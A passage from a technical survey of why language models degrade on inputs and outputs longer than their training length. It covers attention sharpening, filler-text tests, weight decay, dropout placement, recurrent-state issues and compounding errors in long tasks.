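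Developers have used different rates. Qwen and a method called SSMax use log *n*, while YaRN in effect uses (log *n*)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that length alone does not determine the right one. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of tokens whose score is within *t* of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical factor is then the largest value of

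ln *N*(*t*) / *t*

over all gaps *t* above zero. If 9,999 tokens all trail the best one by 2, this gives ln 10,000 / 2, or about 4.6. If nine of them trail by only 0.25, it gives ln 10 / 0.25, or about 9.2. Nine close competitors require twice as much sharpening as thousands of distant ones.

In their measurements, log *n* was not always the best growth rate for β. On inputs longer than the 8,192-token training window of Qwen-7B-Chat, perplexity was lowest when β grew as log *n* raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT model trained from scratch with a separate learned factor for each context length, the best-fitting power was 0.4 to 0.5. A rule tuned on one model may therefore sharpen attention too much or too little in another.

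Scaling still often helps. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a model that mixes softmax and linear attention had only limited success without scaling at finding sentences hidden in inputs beyond its training length. Scaling by a constant factor of 1.5 improved the results, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position improved them most.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaced softmax with a function that can remove irrelevant tokens from the average by giving them a weight of exactly zero. On reversing sequences four times as long as those in training, this function reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 0% for softmax. SSMax did well on copying but struggled with reversal. No method, including those that sharpen attention, could sort sequences more than four times the training length.

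### Answers that lie outside the trained range

A longer input can also require an output outside the range seen in training. In *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random sequences of up to ten zeros and ones and tested them on sequences of up to 50. Models without position encoding could predict the mean of a sequence almost equally well at every length. When the task was to predict the length, the error rose sharply beyond ten tokens with every encoding they tried. The mean is always between 0 and 1, but the length of a 50-token sequence is 50, an answer that never occurred in training.

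A proof for a simplified attention layer supports this. The layer assigns each token a number and outputs the average. It can predict the mean exactly at any length by assigning 1 to each one and 0 to each zero. To predict the length, it would have to assign each token a number equal to the length, but these numbers can't change with length. The best it can do is always output the average trained length, 5.5, which gives a squared error of 44.5², or about 1,980, at length 50.

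This proof concerns what the layer can represent, not extrapolation, since the layer also outputs 5.5 for sequences of one token and of ten. The real transformers failed only beyond the trained lengths. They could in principle infer the length from the attention weight on each sequence's opening marker, which shrinks as the sequence grows.

The researchers reduced the error by training models to predict √*x*, log *x* or 1/√*x* instead of the length *x*, then converting the predictions back. All three targets helped, and 1/√*x* was nearly perfect up to length 35. One possible reason is that its values at longer lengths stay close to the training range. The trained answers run from 1 down to 0.32, and length 50 requires 0.14. The target may also have worked well because it shrinks with length, as the weight on the opening marker does.

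For language, they measure whether predictions change with the amount of context. They cut a text to its last *l*₁ tokens and to its last *l*₂ tokens, with both lengths between half the training length and all of it. If the model's next-token probabilities are *y* and *y*′, the misalignment is the average over texts and lengths of

−Σ (*y*′ ln *y* + *y* ln *y*′),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Across seven models, it had a correlation of −0.85 with scores on LongBench-E, a version of LongBench, compared with −0.55 for training loss. Du, Huang and colleagues do not treat this as proof of cause.

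The measure also mixes inconsistency with uncertainty. Two identical predictions get a misalignment of 1.39 if they split their probability evenly between two tokens, but 0 if they put it all on one token. A model can lower its misalignment by becoming more confident, without becoming more consistent.

Adding the measure to the training loss gave modest gains. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4,096-token passages from books for 200 steps. With a weight of 0.1 on the new term, the LongBench-E score rose from 24.7 to 26.6, and perplexity on 8,192-token texts fell from 6.12 to 5.88. A weight of 0.3 raised the score to 27.1, but a weight of 1.0 lowered it to 19.9 and more than doubled perplexity. On BABILong, a set of questions about facts hidden in long texts, accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose from 37.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy rose from 30% to 38% when one fact was halfway through the text,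 but fell from 75% to 73% when that fact was at the start.

### Tests with irrelevant or blank text

If these internal changes matter in practice, irrelevant text should make a model perform worse even when the text is easy to ignore. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between the information and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

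Two further versions of the test separate the number of tokens from the distance between the information and the question. The first puts blank spaces in front of the whole problem, which adds tokens but leaves that distance unchanged. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. The second uses a mask to hide the filler from attention. The hidden filler adds no tokens to the attention average, so it can't cause dilution, but it puts a long gap between the position numbers of the information and the question. With 30,000 hidden tokens, the two models lost between 7.9 and 50.0 points, depending on the task.

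Neither version isolates the effect of length. Llama and Mistral use RoPE, so the hidden filler puts tokens at unfamiliar or rare distances from each other, and thousands of spaces in a row are an unusual input. Closed models were steadier with blank filler. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 did better on school mathematics problems with the filler than without it.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, added the missing comparison, which uses ordinary filler that the model can see. Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Qwen2.5 1.5B was 96% to 99% accurate with 32,000 tokens of visible filler, made up of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When a mask hid the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Liu concludes that hidden filler harms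 the model because it creates gaps in position that training never contained, not because it makes the input longer.

Filler made of similar statements about other nouns lowered accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. However, some of these statements gave another code for the river, and at 32,000 tokens about 50 did so on average. These contradictions made the question ambiguous, which partly explains the low scores. In shorter inputs where no statement contradicted the right one, accuracy was at least 97%.

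Liu also measured the attention on the relevant statement in 126,473 trials with inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss on the answer, depending on the model, while the logarithm of input length explained at most 8%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply, which suggests that a model can tolerate considerable dilution. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so these figures don't prove that lower attention causes higher loss.

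Answering exam questions was more sensitive. Adding 4,096 tokens of filler lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU from 59.1% to 57.5% when the filler was ordinary text, 53.9% when it was hidden text and 36.0% when it was blank space. Blank space is therefore a poor substitute for neutral text, and it probably made the effect of length look larger in earlier tests. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) also found that the kind of filler mattered. When Korean spelling questions were padded to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, the added length did not generally hurt performance, but English filler made some models much worse.

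Larger models that reason before answering can lose accuracy too. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Tokens, problem alone | Tokens, after Shakespeare |
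|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The models took almost as long as before to reach a first answer but checked it less, and they did not seem confused about the task. To confirm the reduced checking, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000.

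Rare distances are an unlikely explanation, because the problem came right before the reasoning and adding only a few hundred tokens shortened the reasoning in Qwen3.5-27B. Training data could still be responsible if most reasoning examples began with the problem, but Rodionov and colleagues did not test this. Across these experiments, added length alone barely reduced small models' accuracy on simple recall, while irrelevant text often lowered accuracy on harder tasks by an amount that depended on the model and the filler.

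### What training on longer inputs can offset

Dilution and shrinking variance result from averaging, so they also occur within the trained lengths. Training can change the size of the gaps between scores and how later layers handle the resulting outputs. In Hayase and Karakida's small GPT model, the learned factors grew with context length, so ordinary training sharpened attention for longer contexts when the model had a direct way to do so. Without such a factor, a model has to produce the larger gaps through its queries and keys.

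Pretrained models seem to achieve this over a useful range. Qwen2.5 1.5B recalled a statement among 32,000 tokens of neutral text, while the one-layer models of Li and colleagues, trained on at most 16 items, were mostly wrong at 4,096 items. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison. Li and colleagues did not train the one-layer models on 4,096 items, so it is unclear how much of their failure comes from the short training inputs.

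If a model's scores have a fixed maximum and minimum, *r* can't fall below some positive value, and the softmax weight on any single token tends to zero as the input grows. Training on longer inputs can increase the length at which the model fails, but it can't remove the failure without a factor that grows with input length.

Activations also shift in models without softmax attention. Mamba-2, a recurrent model, carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) found that the spread of values in parts of this state grows once the input passes the training length, whereas the spread of attention outputs shrinks. Another recurrent model, RWKV-v6, worked beyond its training length after a small amount of further training with State Passing, which starts a sequence from the final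 state of another.

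## Longer training that makes models worse on longer inputs

A transformer can handle inputs beyond its training length fairly well early in training, then lose that ability as it keeps training on the same kind of data. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) tracked this decline in a model with 400 million parameters. They trained it for roughly 80,000 steps on 40 billion tokens, in sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The model combined NoPE with ALiBi, so it had no untrained position vectors or unfamiliar rotation angles.

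With weight decay, a standard part of training, the model did best on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens after 12,000 to 28,000 steps (roughly 6 to 14 billion tokens). After that, its loss at positions beyond the training length and its RULER score both got worse. Without weight decay, the model peaked at 44,000 steps with a 55% higher RULER score, but lost almost half of that score by the end of training. The learning rate was constant until the last fifth of training, so its final reduction can't have started either decline.

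This looks like overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data, in this case longer texts. The training loss covers only the first 2,000 or so positions. Many settings of the weights predict those positions about equally well but behave differently at position 5,000, and the loss does not favour the ones that still work there. A developer who watched only the loss at the trained length would not notice the decline.

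Variš and Bojar (2021) had already described length-based overfitting in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, which studied transformers that edited strings or translated sentences. Performance dropped sharply on sequences whose lengths differed from those in the training data, and the researchers traced the drop to output length rather than input length.

*BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) independently reports the decline during training, in an ALiBi model with 2.6 billion parameters. A very early checkpoint, at 1.2 tokens per parameter, kept a steady loss on inputs beyond its 2,048-token training length. The last checkpoint trained at that length could not extrapolate far beyond it. But the report attributes the early checkpoint's steady loss to the loss still being poor at every position, so a flat loss curve may only mean that the model had not yet learned to use much context. This objection is weaker for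 the 400-million-parameter model, because its accuracy on long inputs fell.

More pretraining can also help. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that later checkpoints of SmolLM-360M generalised better to longer inputs after fine-tuning on synthetic tasks. Those inputs were longer than the fine-tuning examples but not necessarily longer than the pretraining sequences, so this result is compatible with the finding that longer training can make models worse on longer inputs.

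### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay and dropout are forms of regularisation, changes to training that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Vasylenko and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay strength of 0.1, so weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.99994 at each step, in addition to the usual update. A weight that received no other updates would halve about every 11,600 steps.

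During training, dropout sets a randomly chosen share *p* of the numbers in a vector to zero and divides the others by 1 − *p*, which keeps the average the same. This stops the network from relying too heavily on any single number. Dropout is off when the model is in use.

Developers of large models have mostly kept weight decay and abandoned dropout, and results at ordinary lengths support that choice. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout made models worse at predicting text and answering questions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay in pretraining led to larger gains from later fine-tuning and less overfitting to the training data. The benefit of weight decay for ordinary loss may depend on how long training lasts. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language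 Model Pretraining* (2025), a decay strength of 0.5 usually beat 0.1, except in the longest runs.

It is therefore surprising that weight decay sped up length-based overfitting. Vasylenko and colleagues do not explain why. Weight decay may erase whatever the training loss does not maintain, including behaviour that helps only on longer inputs. This can't be the whole cause, because the model without weight decay declined too. The comparison covers only one decay strength.

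The best form of dropout delayed the decline much more than removing weight decay did. The model trained with it already beat the other two at 12,000 steps, and at 44,000 steps it led the model without weight decay by 60%. These curves show the best of three runs for each setting. Averaged over three runs, the model without weight decay deteriorated more. At the end of training, a transformer with weight decay scored 40.4 on RULER at 2,000 tokens, 3.1 at 4,000 and 0.1 at 8,000. One with dropout instead scored 44.2, 34.8 and 12.3.

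### Why the place of dropout matters

Each attention or feed-forward layer in a transformer adds its output *u* to a running total *r*. The next layer normalises the sum *x* = *r* + *u*, then multiplies it by a weight matrix. Many current models normalise *x* by dividing it by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries, without subtracting the mean.

The conventional place for dropout is on *u*, before the addition and the normalisation. Dividing the surviving numbers by 1 − *p* preserves the average of *x* but makes its squares larger. If *b* is 1 for a surviving number and 0 for a dropped one, the average square of *bu*/(1 − *p*) is

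(1 − *p*) · E[*u*²] / (1 − *p*)² = E[*u*²] / (1 − *p*),

where E stands for the average. The average square of the sum therefore rises by E[*u*²] · *p*/(1 − *p*). Normalisation then divides by a larger number in training than in use, which multiplies the average signal in training by

1 / √(1 + κ*p*/(1 − *p*)), with κ = E[*u*²] / E[*x*²].

With dropout off, this factor is 1, so the next weight matrix receives a larger average signal at inference than in training. If dropout comes after normalisation, the divisor and the average signal are the same in both cases.

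The variance still differs, because dropout adds random variation. Vasylenko and colleagues correct this with variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), which multiplies the surviving numbers by a smaller factor and then adds a constant to all of them. If the normalised numbers have mean μ and variance σ², a number *x̂* becomes

α*bx̂* + β, where α = σ / √((1 − *p*)(σ² + *p*μ²)) and β = μ(1 − α(1 − *p*)).

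For example, a long vector in which half the numbers are 1 and half are 3 has a mean of 2 and a root mean square of √5, or 2.24. Applying dropout with *p* = 0.5 to the whole vector before normalisation leaves the mean at 2 but raises the root mean square to √10, or 3.16.

| Method | Mean after normalisation and dropout | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| In use, no dropout | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 0.63 | 0.60 |
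| Dropout after normalisation | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| VPAD | 0.89 | 0.20 |

Here α is 0.82 and β is 0.53, so a dropped number becomes 0.53 instead of zero.

The example exaggerates the shift in a real model, where dropout affects only the newest part of the running total. If *u* supplies a tenth of the average square and *p* is 0.3, the average signal falls by 2%, though dropout in earlier layers adds to this. The proof also treats the numbers in a vector as independent and identically distributed. If their mean is zero, the mean does not shift.

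Experiments with the 400-million-parameter model nevertheless agreed with the theory about which placement is better. Dropout before normalisation did worse than no regularisation on long-text loss and on retrieving a single hidden item. Dropout after normalisation did better, and VPAD did best. At 8,000 tokens, VPAD scored about 50 on retrieval, compared with under 30 for ordinary dropout after normalisation. VPAD's loss was slightly higher within the first 2,000 tokens, the only part that ordinary training measures.

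Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about dropout in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained transformers to add numbers and, as Vasylenko and colleagues report, found that a dropout rate of 0.2 severely impaired accuracy on longer sums. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to where the dropout was placed, but their own experiments do not include addition.

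### Retrieval at 64 times the training length

To test dropout in a larger model, Vasylenko and colleagues continued training SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They started from a checkpoint trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and trained it on a billion more tokens at the same sequence length. SmolLM3 has some layers with RoPE and some without position encoding (NoPE). The researchers gave the RoPE layers a sliding window, so that each token attends only to the 4,096 most recent ones, and left the NoPE layers unchanged.

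The training sequences were no longer than the window, so the window excluded nothing. On longer inputs, it keeps every distance in the rotary layers within the trained range, while the NoPE layers still attend to the whole text. The table shows the results with *p* = 0.3. In the retrieval test, the model has to find one item hidden in filler.

| Further training | Retrieval, 8,000 | Retrieval, 16,000 | Retrieval, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
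|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| With or without weight decay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The sliding window alone did not help, so unfamiliar rotary distances can't have been the only obstacle. But all the dropout runs used the window, so they do not show how dropout would affect a model with ordinary RoPE layers.

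Perfect retrieval at 64 times the training length also overstates how well the model handles long text. On the wider set of RULER tasks, its score fell by about two-thirds between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Dropout lowered the average on eight short benchmarks from 68.8 to 65.7 with ordinary dropout after normalisation and to 67.2 with VPAD. With *p* = 0.1 the average did not fall, but VPAD's retrieval score was then only 57.2 at 16,000 tokens.

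Training on more and longer data can still work better. In another experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM3 on 1.5 billion tokens in 8,000-token sequences, using VPAD and attention scaling. On tasks it had to learn from examples in the input, this model scored 74.1 at 128,000 tokens and 76.2 at 512,000. The released SmolLM3, which had about 100 billion tokens of extra training and was extended with YaRN, scored higher at 128,000 tokens (83.3) but lower at 512,000 (57.4).

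### Recurrent models and unfamiliar states

A similar decline occurs in recurrent models, whose fixed-size state has to summarise the whole text so far. In Mamba-2 and many related models, each token *x*ₜ updates the state *h* and produces an output *y*:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ = *C*ₜᵀ*h*ₜ.

*A*ₜ controls how much of the old state remains, *B*ₜ what the new token adds, and *C*ₜ what the model reads out. The model needs no position encoding and its memory use does not grow with the text, so it could in principle process text of any length.

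The values in the state can still leave the range that training covered. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, and each token multiplies it by 0.9999 and then adds 1. The state is about 1,852 after 2,048 tokens and 5,592 after 8,192. If each token multiplies it by 0.99 instead, the state levels off at 100 within the first thousand tokens. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* reports that in a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the spread of values in the state nearly doubled between the training length of 2,048 tokens and position 8,192, mostly because of a few attention-like units called heads.

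In that study, Buitrago and Gu propose that recurrent models fail when long inputs produce states that did not occur in training. Ordinary training starts every sequence from a zero state, so it covers only the states that arise within one training length. To test this, they trained three Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with other starting states.

| Starting state | Result on longer text |
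|---|---|
| Random noise with a fixed spread | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, none at 780 million or 1.3 billion |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models, failure in the largest |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence (State Passing) | All three worked up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the previous chunk of the same text | All three worked up to 32,000 tokens |

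The closer the starting states were to real ones, the better the models did. With State Passing, one sequence in ten still started from a zero state, so that the models also learned to predict text with nothing before it. After 500 steps, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens worked on texts of 128,000 tokens. The model trained with State Passing had larger states than the original at almost every position, so large values alone were not the problem. Its states stopped changing much after the training length.

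A model could achieve low loss on long text by ignoring all but the last 2,000 tokens. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models to retrieve a five-digit number from filler, using matched noise and sequences of 2,048 tokens. The 780-million-parameter model then retrieved the number with perfect accuracy from sequences of 256,000 tokens. State Passing also helped a small model copy strings. After training on strings of 50 to 100 characters, the model correctly copied 47% of the characters in 300-character strings, compared with 27% without State Passing.

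These repairs support the data explanation, because training the model on the missing states removed most of the failure. The timing of the failure fits that explanation less well. In an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences, the failure appeared only after the model had trained on at least 7.5 times the data the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend, or about 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints had not trained on states from longer texts either, but they did not fail on longer inputs.

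Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, had independently found the same pattern. They trained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 on sequences of 512 tokens and tested it throughout training. Over time, the model gradually got better at retrieving a number from inputs of up to 512 tokens and worse at retrieving one from longer inputs.

Their explanation is that the state was too large for such short sequences. It could hold nearly everything in them, so the model never had to learn to forget, and longer texts overfilled it. In one layer of another Mamba-2 model, three heads still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. Making the model forget slightly more, without further training, reduced its loss on long texts. The researchers also found that the minimum training length needed to learn to forget grows in proportion to the size of the state.

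An overfilled state is also unfamiliar to the model, so the two explanations are hard to separate. State Passing could help under either explanation. It exposes the model to realistic states, and because those states describe an unrelated text, it also gives the model practice at discarding useless information.

Vasylenko and colleagues found that dropout also helps Mamba-2. In an 85-million-parameter version trained at 1,000 tokens, retrieval scores at 2,000 tokens averaged 30.5 with weight decay, 50.6 without weight decay and 76.4 with VPAD. The standard deviations across the three runs of each setting were 16 to 31 points. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version, further training with either form of dropout after normalisation raised retrieval at 16,000 tokens from 0% to 100%, while ordinary further training left it at 0%.

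### Different outcomes from the same data

The 400-million-parameter model had no training examples beyond its training length at any step or under any setting. This missing data can explain why nothing in training prevented the model from failing on longer inputs, but not why it failed at 80,000 steps after doing much better at 20,000, or why dropout reduced the failure. Which solution a model learns, among those that fit the training data equally well, also depends on the optimiser, the regularisation and the length of training.

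Averaging saved checkpoints gives particularly direct evidence because it involves no new training. When Vasylenko and colleagues averaged the weights of 20 SmolLM3 checkpoints and added the sliding window, retrieval at 8,000 tokens rose from 0% to 66.4%, but the RULER score at the trained length fell from 83.4 to 61.6.

Smaller details of training also affect performance on longer inputs. When Buitrago and Gu lengthened the learning-rate warmup from 10% of training to 25%, a small Mamba-2 got worse on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on longer sums varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

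Training a recurrent model sends a signal backwards from each error to the earlier states that contributed to it, and the signal can fade or grow on the way. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) rescaled this signal to keep its strength steady, without changing the training data, the loss or how the model computes its predictions. After training at 4,000 tokens, the models had lower loss in all 14 comparisons on longer texts of up to 128,000 tokens. In a separate retrieval task, accuracy was 0.6% when the signal was stopped from passing between blocks of 128 tokens, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training. A model can therefore fail to learn from the long-range examples it needs even when the dataset contains them.

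The architecture also affects what a model learns from the same data. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WavePrune*, trained GPT-2 models with RoPE on 2,048-token sequences and limited each rotating pair of coordinates to distances within its first full turn. This left loss at the trained length about the same but made it much lower at 4,096 tokens in all three model sizes. They suggest that the limit leads models to learn patterns that also hold at other lengths instead of overfitting to the training length.

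Short experiments can therefore make an architecture seem to handle long inputs better than it will after full training. *BTLM-3B-8K* says that the paper introducing ALiBi reported impressive extrapolation from a model trained on only 0.4 tokens per parameter. BTLM was trained on 236 tokens per parameter, with the last quarter of training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and its loss began to rise beyond about 9,200 tokens.

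## Errors that grow over a model's own output

In most of the tests so far, the model read a long text that someone else had written. When a model writes a long text, it must continue from its own words. Ordinary training never exposes the model to its own mistakes, so researchers call this mismatch between pretraining and generation "exposure bias".

The mismatch can grow with every token, even if the model predicts human text equally well at every position. Let *d*ₖ be the average amount by which the model's loss on human text at position *k* exceeds the lowest loss any model could reach. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Between human texts and model-written texts of *t* tokens, it equals

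*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₜ.

None of these terms can be negative. With an excess of 0.01 at every position, the divergence is 1 after 100 tokens and 10 after 1,000. This sum counts harmless differences in wording as well as errors, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean the text is bad.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measured such drift in a model that generates streams of financial messages. The model continued 4,096 real streams on its own, and the study compared the generated messages with the real ones in blocks of 25. The divergence was 3.1 times as large in the last block as in the first, while the divergence between real messages and other real messages stayed flat. More pretraining left the build-up about the same, but adversarial post-training reduced it by 26%. The result may not carry over to text.

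### From single mistakes to failed tasks

Long outputs would often fail even without any drift. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The share of outputs with no mistakes is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* = 1%, the chance that an output is fully correct is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. It falls to 50% at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. Cutting *e* to 0.1%, for example, moves the 50% point to 693 steps. Success falls steeply on longer tasks even if *e* stays constant, so a steep fall is no evidence that the model gets worse during the task.

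The formula fails if mistakes cause further mistakes. Suppose the error rate is 1% until the first mistake and 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps, the average number of mistakes is 4.3, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%, and the error rate at the last step is 6.7%. The share of perfect outputs is 37% in both cases, because the higher rate applies only to outputs that already contain a mistake. A test that counts only perfect outputs therefore can't detect the effect, which matters most in tasks where a model could recover from one mistake but not from several.

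### Wrong answers in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect by giving models a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common words a number from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its own previous total by the right amount, so one mistake did not make all later turns wrong.

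Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Either the growing input or the model's earlier mistakes could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

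Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The Qwen3 models avoided this decline when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking other models to write out their steps did not remove the decline, so the reinforcement learning behind Qwen3's reasoning mode may also matter.

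Accumulated content best explains self-conditioning, because the comparison was always made at the same turn. Whether this content causes errors because it is unfamiliar, as exposure bias would imply, is less clear. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the text in the most likely way, as pretraining taught them to, and a page of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums. If so, the models are following a familiar pattern, which would also explain why larger models are no less affected. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

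A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step task without reasoning. At each step the model had to number a record, add two integers and report whether it had seen the record's code before. It never miscounted in 20 runs. In a follow-up, Serval raised one of the model's own record numbers by 10 around step 100, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval put a reminder of the true number before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

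The model got worse at recognising repeated codes, and its rate of first errors rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. But for codes that came back after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so being late in the task did not by itself make the model miss more of them. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which occurred only late, and from new codes that the model mistook for repeats, which happened once before step 200 and 39 times after it. The design does not separate two possible causes of these false alarms, the number of codes already seen and the longer input.

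Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that whether an individual step is correct is subjective in such tasks.

Much newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on building working 3D scenes in code. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both run in the programming tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as with only a few. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less in another tool, Codex CLI, so the decline depends on more than the model. The benchmark does not separate the effect of earlier errors from the greater difficulty of longer tasks.

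### Reasoning with a fixed number of steps

A model trained only on outputs of one length can also get the length wrong when a task requires another. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to transform strings of letters and write out each intermediate result. One operation replaced every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moved the first letter to the end of the string.

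Models trained only on two-step problems failed on problems with one or three steps. In one example, the model had to shift the letters of AABD once, which gives NNOQ. It wrote some stray letters and then NNOQ, but then added the second step that every training example contained, shifting the letters again and answering AABD. Including more one-step examples in a training set of the same size raised accuracy on one-step problems and lowered it on two-step ones.

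The result also held for larger models after fine-tuning. The table shows how often the whole output was correct when all the fine-tuning examples had two steps.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 100% | 0.26% |

Training data explain this failure. Late positions are not the cause, since one-step outputs are shorter than those in training, and the failure occurred without any accumulated mistakes.

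The result may not apply to the reasoning of large models in general. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter puzzles lack the variety of natural language, and that only the developers know what commercial models were trained on. Their fine-tuning also used about three million examples in one rigid format, which can teach a model to write two steps every time, whatever it could do before. Pretraining data, by contrast, contain arguments of many lengths, and models trained to reason vary the length of their reasoning widely, as in the tests by Rodionov and colleagues.

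Changing the number of steps also changed the format of the question. Each problem lists its operations after the string, so a one-step problem has one marker where every training example had two. Elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues give removing a marker as an example of an unfamiliar format. The model may therefore have failed because the question looked different.

They also prove that if the loss never exceeds *B*, the expected loss on new problems is at most the training loss plus 2*B*Δ and a small sampling term, where Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. When the two distributions don't overlap, Δ is 1 and the bound exceeds *B*. Any result then satisfies it, including perfect accuracy, so the bound doesn't predict the failures in the table.

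### What post-training changes at each position

Some methods for training a model after pretraining use text the model wrote itself. Reinforcement learning, for example, has the model write whole answers and rewards the correct ones. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers proposed reinforcement learning in 2015 as a remedy for exposure bias.

The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined where reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions within a response. The team compared each trained model's predictions with the original model's at every token of responses that trained models had written to competition mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-32B, the predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another.

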